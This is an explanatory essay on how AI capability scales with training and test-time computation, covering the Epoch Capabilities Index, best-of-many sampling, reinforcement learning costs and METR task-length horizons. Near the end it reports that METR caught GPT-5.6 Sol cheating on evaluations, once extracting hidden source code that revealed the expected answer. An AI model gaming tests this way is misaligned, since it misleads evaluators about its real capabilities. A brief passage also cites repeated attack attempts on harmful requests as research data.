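Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2023, in which a model learns many separate skills, starting with those needed most often to predict text. Suppose the nth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to n^(−1.1). Once the model has learned the first n skills, the loss from all the others is roughly proportional to n^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many skills. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of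 parameters, this loss is roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.1, not far from Kaplan's exponent of about −1/13.

Either explanation can fit almost any exponent if researchers are free to choose the number of dimensions or the frequencies of the skills, so fitting the observed exponents is weak evidence for either one. Testing them requires measuring those quantities separately.

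The second explanation also suggests why loss may be a poor guide to ability. A skill needed only once in a billion tokens of text barely affects the average loss, but it might let a model find an error in a proof. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares prediction loss to human reaction time. Reaction time has natural units and correlates weakly with intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever.

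### The Epoch Capabilities Index

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 with about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Users noticed a clear improvement each time. Ord calls this a paradox because progress has been impressive per year but poor per unit of computation. His explanation is that a big company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were vast.

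Researchers need a scale that covers both weak and strong models to measure how much better each model was. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) covers too narrow a range. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on the hardest mathematics tests, and recent models score near 100 percent on the easy ones. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine many benchmarks into one scale.

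Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once. If two models were tested on different benchmarks, Epoch can still compare them through other models tested on both. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

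According to Cunningham and colleagues, ECI rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. This rate has looked roughly constant over many orders of magnitude. If ECI is a good measure of intelligence, Altman's claim that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources is about right.

The table shows what this means for two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). The last column uses the slope of 6.5.

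| Benchmark | Slope | Score at ECI 140 | Score at ECI 150 | ECI points from 20% to 80% | Increase in computation from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | 35 | about 200 times |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | 13 | about 8 times |

Each ECI point multiplies the odds of success by e^α. The odds therefore grow as a power of training computation, with an exponent of about 0.5 for WeirdML and 1.4 for ARC-AGI. In the board games, Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago, and Andy Jones's results for Hex imply one of about 1.3. The similarity between the benchmark and board game exponents is probably a coincidence, but in both cases the logarithm of the odds rises linearly with the logarithm of computation.

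The slope of the line is less certain than its straightness suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that data on computation are scarce for closed models, especially recent ones, and that tests of smaller models are patchy. Newer models also tend to use better methods as well as more computation, so fitting one line to all models counts the gains from better methods as gains from computation.

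*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by comparing models within families, each trained with the same methods and data at several sizes. On the paper's original scale, which has much larger units than ECI, capability rose by an average of 0.17 units per factor of e within families and 0.22 across all models. Reducing the ECI slope in the same proportion would give about 11 points per tenfold increase, not 15.

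### Whether the index forces a straight line

The straight line is evidence about how test scores respond to computation, because the fitting procedure does not guarantee a straight line. Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using any information about computation or release dates. If scores had followed S-curves when plotted against computation rather than its logarithm, the same procedure would have produced a capability measure that rose in proportion to computation.

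The size of each step, however, depends on the assumed S-curve. On a benchmark with a slope of one, the formula counts a rise from 27 to 50 percent as one unit and a rise from 50 to 88 percent as two. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that other curves would fit the scores just as well. The author considers this a minor problem if every benchmark has the same curve apart from its position and width. Without that assumption, the data show the order of the models but not the distances between them. The ECI charts provide little evidence about those distances, because they look similar when each model's ECI is replaced with its rank. The correlation between ECI and rank is about 0.97.

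The shape of the returns depends on the scale used to measure capability. For convenience, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI. On that scale, doubling training computation multiplies capability by 2^6.5, or about 90. The same models and test scores that show logarithmic returns in ECI therefore show steeply increasing returns in e^ECI. They say that the factor of 90 depends on their choice of scale, and they use it only in a calculation where the choice cancels out.

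A further objection is that people design benchmarks to separate the models that exist now or will exist soon. If AI progress were slowing down but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models would still climb from near zero to near 100 percent at the usual pace, and progress would look steady. The fitting procedure can in principle detect this narrowing because some models are tested on both old and new benchmarks, but this relies on the assumption that all the curves have the same shape.

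This may have affected a well-known result from Ho and colleagues, who found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, shortly before developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The essay on the y-axis notes that many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning were released at around the same time. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which might mean that the index was stretched at the top. The result is also uncertain because when Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their method reported one 38 percent of the time on average.

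Changes in benchmarks over time can't easily explain a trend within one family of models, because the developer released the whole family together. Comparisons within families are therefore the better evidence that ability grows roughly logarithmically with computation. But Ho and colleagues' main analysis included only three families of four models each, and four points are too few to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.

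### Converting computation into IQ points

The LessWrong argument that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points relies on the width of these curves. It equates their width from 10 to 90 percent with the roughly 50 IQ points that span the same range on a typical IQ question.

Epoch's slopes allow a rough check of the argument's range of 25 to 100 IQ points per order of magnitude of computation. Going from a score of 10 percent to 90 percent takes about 21 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 55 on WeirdML. At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in computation, that is 1.4 and 3.7 orders of magnitude, so one order of magnitude would be worth about 36 IQ points based on ARC-AGI and 14 based on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI figure is in the lower part of the range, and the WeirdML figure is below it. The shallower slope within model families would lower both figures, and two benchmarks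 aren't a representative sample.

The check also shows why the objection about benchmark design seriously weakens this argument. The figure of 50 IQ points comes from individual questions, while a benchmark contains many. Adding easy and hard questions to a benchmark widens its curve, which lowers the number of IQ points per order of magnitude without changing any model. To avoid this, researchers would have to give people and models the same individual questions and compare the widths of the curves.

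The range greatly affects long extrapolations. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 9 orders of magnitude of effective compute if each added 100 points, 18 if each added 50, and 36 if each added 25. Forethought cites Epoch estimates that computation has grown about fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the amount needed by about a factor of three each year. Together, these make effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. At that pace, the three cases would take about 8, 17 and 33 years. In the middle case, raw computation alone would have to grow about ten-billionfold, so the current pace would almost certainly end long before then.

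### Cheaper training every year

Ho and colleagues model capability C as a function of training computation F, with C = k ln F + b. The slope k measures how much a larger training run helps, and b measures how good the methods are. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less computation.

With k at 0.168 and b rising by about 0.30 a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. But the slope, k, is in the exponent, so a small error in it changes this estimate a lot. The table shows the result for each of the three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series.

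| Family used to estimate the slope | Slope k | Yearly fall in computation needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less computation. By this method, the computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. Direct comparisons can be badly misleading over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after the model Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation, which would be a 240-million-fold improvement if that rate continued for a year.

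Other estimates are mostly lower. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of 3x a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and estimates of 3.5x and 10x a year for the whole training process. They also report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with better methods accounting for 0.30 of that. Fourfold annual growth in computation would add about 0.23, nearly all the rest. Each input adds a steady amount of capability per year because each has grown exponentially.

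In this description, better methods leave the returns to computation logarithmic. Ord likewise says that a year of algorithmic progress only reduces the computation needed by a constant factor. If each further gain took ten times the computation before the improvement, it still does afterwards, but starting from a smaller amount. He adds that a new way of learning could change the relationship between computation and performance. People become generally intelligent without reading an entire internet of text, so far more efficient learning must be possible.

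Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that better data accounts for most of that progress. They think filtering poor text out of the training data gives a one-time boost, but developers could keep making new data for the later stages of training, perhaps with help from AI.

### Gains that depend on scale

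An improvement may also be worth more in a large training run than in a small one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better pretraining methods cut the computation needed by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 8 and 98. A yearly rate for algorithmic progress is therefore misleading without the size of the training run it applies to.

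Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability (on a different scale from ECI), A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is training computation. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. If T then grows to 1,000 as well, capability rises to 1,000,000. If capability worked this way, researchers who found better algorithms without getting more computers would soon stop raising capability.

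Gundlach's result doesn't prove that the real world is like this. Developers have been making training runs larger, so they have had much more reason to look for methods that work well at large scale than for other methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if computation stopped growing, researchers might find methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent.

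## Letting a model reason for longer

After training, a developer can still get better answers from a model by using more computation on each question, known as test-time compute. The model can make many separate attempts or write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Varying test-time compute is a fairly direct way to test Sourbut's question about thinking harder without new observations, because the model and its information stay the same.

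### The best of many proposals

Suppose a model produces k independent proposals and a perfect judge keeps the best one. Let X be the quality of a single proposal, and let M(t) be the average value of e^(tX), called the moment-generating function of X. If M(t) is finite for some positive t, we can bound how fast the best proposal improves as k grows.

1. The exponential function curves upward, so e^(t × expected best quality) is at most the expected value of e^(t × best quality). This is Jensen's inequality.
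2. The best proposal is one of the k, and e^(tX) is always positive, so e^(t × best quality) is at most the sum of e^(tX) over all k proposals.
3. The expected value of that sum is k × M(t).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives: expected best quality ≤ (ln k + ln M(t))/t.

For any fixed t, doubling k adds (ln 2)/t to this limit, so the expected quality of the best proposal grows at most logarithmically with k. The limit holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that makes it lowest. For a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, ln M(t) is σ²t²/2, and the limit is lowest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k). This grows more slowly than ln k.

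The table compares this limit with the actual expected best under three distributions. The columns use different units, so only the growth down each column matters.

| Proposals (k) | Normal, upper limit | Normal, expected best | Exponential, expected best | Pareto, expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1σ | 1.5σ | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.7σ | 3.2σ | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3σ | 4.9σ | 14.4 | 1,772 |

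If the quality of proposals is normally distributed, increasing their spread can improve the expected best as much as drawing many more samples. Ten proposals from a model with twice the spread have an expected best of about 3.1σ, nearly as good as a thousand from the original. If quality is exponentially distributed, the returns to sampling are almost exactly logarithmic.

The limit does not hold for the Pareto distribution. In the table, the chance that a proposal's quality exceeds x is 1/x², so excellent proposals are rare, but much less rare than under a normal distribution. M(t) is infinite for every positive t, so the argument above does not apply, and the expected best quality grows as the square root of k. More generally, if the chance of exceeding x is x^(−a), with a above 1, the expected best quality grows as k^(1/a), which is a power law.

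Whether the tail is heavy depends partly on the scale used to measure output. Suppose a proposal's quality is normally distributed with σ = 1, but its value in dollars is e raised to its quality. The best of ten proposals is typically worth about 5 times the median proposal, the best of a thousand about 26 times and the best of a million about 130 times. Dollar value therefore grows much faster than logarithmically with the number of proposals, although only the scale has changed and the proposals are the same.

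Heavy tails also make the judge's accuracy more important. Mistakenly picking the second-best of a thousand proposals loses about a tenth of the expected gain in the normal case, but half of the expected quality in the Pareto case.

### Repeated attempts at checkable tasks

Some tasks have a nearly perfect checker that takes little compute to run, such as a program that verifies proofs. If a model has a fixed chance p of solving such a task on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. If p is 10 percent, the chance that every attempt fails is 35 percent after ten attempts and 0.003 percent after a hundred.

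Over a whole set of tasks, progress is much slower. For example, AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming competitions, was still improving at a million attempts per problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem in five sets of mathematics and programming tasks, and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

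On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model's coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02 percent to 7.1 percent with 10,000 attempts. For many models and tasks, coverage c after k attempts followed c ≈ exp(ak^b), with a and b both negative. Under this formula, once most problems are solved, the unsolved share falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts.

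This seems to contradict the exponential formula for a single problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that averaging over problems of different difficulty reconciles the two. The table illustrates this with three problems that a model solves on 50, 5 and 0.5 percent of attempts.

| Attempts | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem | Average coverage |
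|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 48% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 39% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

Average coverage rises by about 30 points with each of the first two tenfold increases, so returns look logarithmic even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. The same thing happens when psychologists average the practice curves of fast and slow learners. Cotton-Barratt gives a similar explanation for logarithmic returns to research, in which the difficulty of problems spans many orders of magnitude.

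Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The average failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b) if the density of problems with a small success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. If success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). If b is 0.3, many more problems are nearly impossible, and halving the failure rate takes about ten times as many attempts.

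They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had repeatedly tried to get models to answer. In both sets, the failure rate on each item fell exponentially with more attempts. The explanation is more convincing because it also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average failure rate on the harmful requests fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded against that model within the permitted number of attempts, so it lacked the usual tail of nearly impossible items.

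Extrapolating these curves is still risky, because after 10,000 failures we can't tell a problem the model would solve once in a million attempts from one it can never solve. The Pythia models, for example, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

Brown and colleagues also found that coverage curves for models in the same family had similar slopes on a logarithmic axis, with better models' curves further to the left, so a better model needed fewer attempts by a roughly constant factor to reach the same coverage. Cheap models could make up for needing more attempts with their lower price. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6 percent of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

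### Picking out the right answer

Coverage helps users only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. The tests in a software project can pick out a working fix, but an ordinary mathematics question with an unknown answer has no such test. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the one that a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) rated highest, and combining the two methods. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

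Voting stops helping because extra attempts only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, a vote over enough attempts will almost certainly pick that wrong answer.

A related problem is that a checker's occasional acceptance of wrong answers does the most damage on hard problems, where extra attempts would otherwise be most useful. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right on 10 percent of attempts, about 92 percent of accepted answers are right. If the model is right once in 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts about a hundred wrong answers for each right one, so only about 1 percent of accepted answers are right. Running more attempts doesn't change that percentage, but reducing the rate of false acceptances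 to 0.01 percent raises it to about 50 percent.

Even automatic tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In the programming competition data, 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. They also read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers on grade-school mathematics and found that over 90 percent were logically sound, so a better checker would have had sound reasoning to detect.

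Whether a reasoner can check its ideas just by thinking matters a lot for whether it can beat logarithmic returns without new data. A mathematician can check a proof this way, but nobody can fully check a plan for a new product without trying it, which produces new data. The returns to generating more such plans depend on how well the reasoner can judge them in advance.

### One long chain of reasoning

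In a single chain of reasoning, a model can use earlier steps to improve later ones, whereas separate attempts don't use what it learned from earlier failures. The returns then depend on how fast the improvements shrink. If the first revision adds 1 unit of quality, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, the total after t revisions is about ln t + 0.58. These totals match the exponential column in the table of best proposals, so refinement at this rate is no better than drawing t proposals and keeping the best. If every revision adds the same amount, returns are linear. If each adds 90 percent as much as the last, the total never exceeds ten times the first gain.

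A combination lock shows how large the advantage of working in sequence can be. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, and someone who learns only whether the whole combination is right may have to try them all. If the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right, 60 tries are enough. Each extra digit multiplies the work by ten in the first case and adds ten tries in the second. The difference comes from feedback on each digit, so a good checker matters here too, and it has to judge partial solutions as well as finished answers.

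Developers have increasingly used this kind of feedback. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the refinement loop, in which a system writes a program to solve a puzzle and then repeatedly improves it, the defining theme of that year's competition on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. The top score among 1,455 teams was 24 percent. The loop's prominence in the competition shows that the method was popular, but not how quickly its gains shrank.

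Human results suggest that, at least in 2024, better returns were possible than AI systems were getting. Forethought reproduces a chart by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, of performance on machine-learning research tasks under different time limits. On a logarithmic time axis, the curve for human experts was clearly steeper than the curves for AI systems, so the experts gained more from each doubling of their time. However, the experts were running experiments as well as thinking, and the AI systems in the chart are now several generations old.

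### OpenAI's first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The announcement included two charts of its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against the computation used for reasoning at test time. The other plotted it against the computation used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and becomes more likely to use the reasoning that succeeded. Both charts had logarithmic horizontal axes without numbers, and accuracy rose in a fairly straight line on each.

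In *How well does RL scale* (2025), Ord worked out from the spacing of the axes that each of these charts covered about a hundredfold increase in computation. Accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent when the extra computation went to reasoning, but only from about 33 to 66 percent when it went to reinforcement learning. He found similar gains from reasoning for several other models and tests.

More reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 16, and more reinforcement learning multiplied them by about 4. The odds therefore grew as roughly the 0.6 power of the amount of reasoning and the 0.3 power of the amount of reinforcement learning. The exponent for reasoning happens to match the one for chess programs.

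Brown and colleagues got similar straight lines by brute force, as Forethought's essay points out, so a straight line on a chart like this isn't evidence of clever reasoning. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but he said OpenAI's data gave little support either way. Reducing the compute needed for every score by the same factor would only move the line to the left. He would be more impressed by a higher ceiling or a steeper line, like the one alpha-beta pruning gives game-playing programs.

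OpenAI's next major model, o3, scored 76 percent on the original ARC-AGI puzzles with its low setting and 88 percent with its high setting. The high setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, 150 times as much as the low one. An untrained person would solve a puzzle for about $3. Ord (2025) later reported that the organisers had raised their estimate for the low setting from $20 to $200, and presumed that the estimate for the high setting had also risen tenfold.

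Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. They seem to have fallen much faster. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 85 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $1.87 each, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. Developers may have given this test unusual attention because it is well known, so costs on other tasks may not have fallen as fast.

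### Is reinforcement learning a poor investment?

Ord mainly concluded that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. If each hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the odds by four, it takes two such increases to match the sixteenfold gain from reasoning. Extending the line in percentage points instead would give a factor of about 4,000. Ord found a similar slope in a later OpenAI chart, where a 10,000-fold increase raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26 to 88 percent.

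These increases were affordable because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If it accounts for 1 percent of the cost of training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by 9 percent. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, increasing it tenfold makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were close to it.

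He also argued that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning productively, about 30 times longer in one early example. Users pay for the longer reasoning with every question, whereas a developer pays for training once. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, an abstract of the same analysis, predicts that most future gains from this approach will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

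One commenter on Ord's post objected that he had compared more reinforcement learning with longer reasoning only where both work. The commenter argued that more reinforcement learning also raises the ceiling a model approaches as it reasons for longer, so the model can solve some tasks that no amount of reasoning could have solved before. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning enables longer reasoning and said this was his point, since users still pay for the reasoning. They continued to disagree about price. The commenter expected people to pay much more for models that can do longer and more valuable tasks. Ord replied that many consumers pay about a dollar a day and few could pay a thousand, though he allowed that some businesses might.

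The value of a single answer can also jump when spending passes a threshold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. The log-x chart would look just as discouraging, but the customer might be delighted. The post expresses uncertainty about how common such thresholds are.

Ord explains the shallow slope by noting that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as learning to predict text does. Another commenter pointed out that a constant disadvantage would move the line to the right without making it less steep. The disadvantage would have to grow during training to change the slope.

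Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning improves models largely by making them reason for longer, but questions both the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that the cost will last. The figure comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis. In a separate, much smaller-scale study, one method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of another. This objection is serious because doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100, the same as for reasoning.

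Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than on real work, which would exaggerate the fall in price.

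Newer models don't always use more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a combined test of about ten benchmarks, found that GPT-5.6 Sol used about 15,000 output tokens per task, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 while using fewer tokens. This is some evidence against Ord's prediction, though developers could have reduced token use by making larger models that cost more per token.

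Returns remain logarithmic when costs fall, just as they do when training methods improve. If it still takes a hundredfold increase in reasoning to move a model from 20 to 80 percent, and the price falls fivefold each year, then in just under three years the larger amount of reasoning will cost what the smaller amount costs now.

### More effort for less money

Comparing different models mixes the effect of reasoning with everything else that differs between them. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but cost seven times as much, at $13.62 per puzzle. Many models now have an effort setting that controls how long they reason, so researchers can compare the same model's results at different settings.

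These comparisons often show a plateau. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says scores typically approach a limit as thinking time increases. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the high and maximum settings both score 97.5 percent on the original puzzles, and they score 88.3 and 90.4 percent respectively on ARC-AGI-2. Much of this plateau is due to scores already being close to 100 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, going from the high to the maximum setting still removed nearly a fifth of the remaining errors.

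Extra reasoning can also appear to lower scores. In ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, o3 scored 6.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at 83 cents per puzzle, while o3-pro, a version that reasons for longer, scored 4.9 percent at $7.55 per puzzle. With scores this low, chance results on a few puzzles could explain the difference.

The September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 are much stranger. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores and total costs at six effort settings, with two versions of the software that connects the model to the games. The standard version lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

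| Effort | Notes only: score | Notes only: cost | Reasoning preserved: score | Reasoning preserved: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

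With notes only, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost. The cost probably fell because a model that reasons longer before each move needs fewer moves, so there are fewer turns to pay for. Over this range, the returns to reasoning aren't logarithmic or even diminishing when plotted against total cost, since better results cost less. But the low setting did much worse than no extra reasoning, so more reasoning doesn't always help.

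Preserving the model's reasoning helped more than any increase in effort. With no extra effort, it raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent at less than half the cost. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping past reasoning and compressing long histories roughly tripled that model's score with fewer output tokens, because it no longer had to work out the same things again. Scores can therefore rise slowly with reasoning time because the system wastes much of its reasoning, and fixing that may be far cheaper than paying for more reasoning.

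## The length of tasks AI agents can complete

An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Many tasks fail if a single step goes wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. It therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that is ln 0.5/ln p steps long.

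| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 |

Each gain in accuracy is a tenth of the one before, but the length of task grows about tenfold every time. Once errors are rare, the length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The improvement between the last two rows would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it would raise the chance of completing a 2,000-step task from 14 to 82 percent. An agent that learned to catch and repair nine in ten of its errors would gain just as much without getting any better at individual steps.

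### Adding up numbers

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make AI progress look slower than it is. The paper also tests how long language models can keep going on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

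Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the gains from size didn't seem to diminish, though no family had more than four sizes to compare.

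Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because earlier errors made later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this by rewriting the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The largest models stayed nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but they still became less accurate when it had many. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering weren't affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

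Reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six, while its reasoning counterpart R1 could add over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini one in 540. Their accuracies per step would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, even though GPT-5 could handle tasks 18 times as long.

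### Measuring tasks in human hours

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent on the tasks, usually six times per task, and fits an S-curve of success against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. This horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

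Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these estimates from METR's chart:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's first paper on the measure, from March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Poleg's dashboard *Old/New*, which uses METR's results file up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. At those rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.8 and 7.1 a year, respectively.

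The estimates have changed several times. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. In March it corrected a statistical mistake. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but it was about three hours on the chart Lee used.

The margins of error for the newest models are far larger than these revisions. METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

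In June, METR (2026) ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It caught the model cheating more often than it had caught any public model tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

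### Do agents have a half-life?

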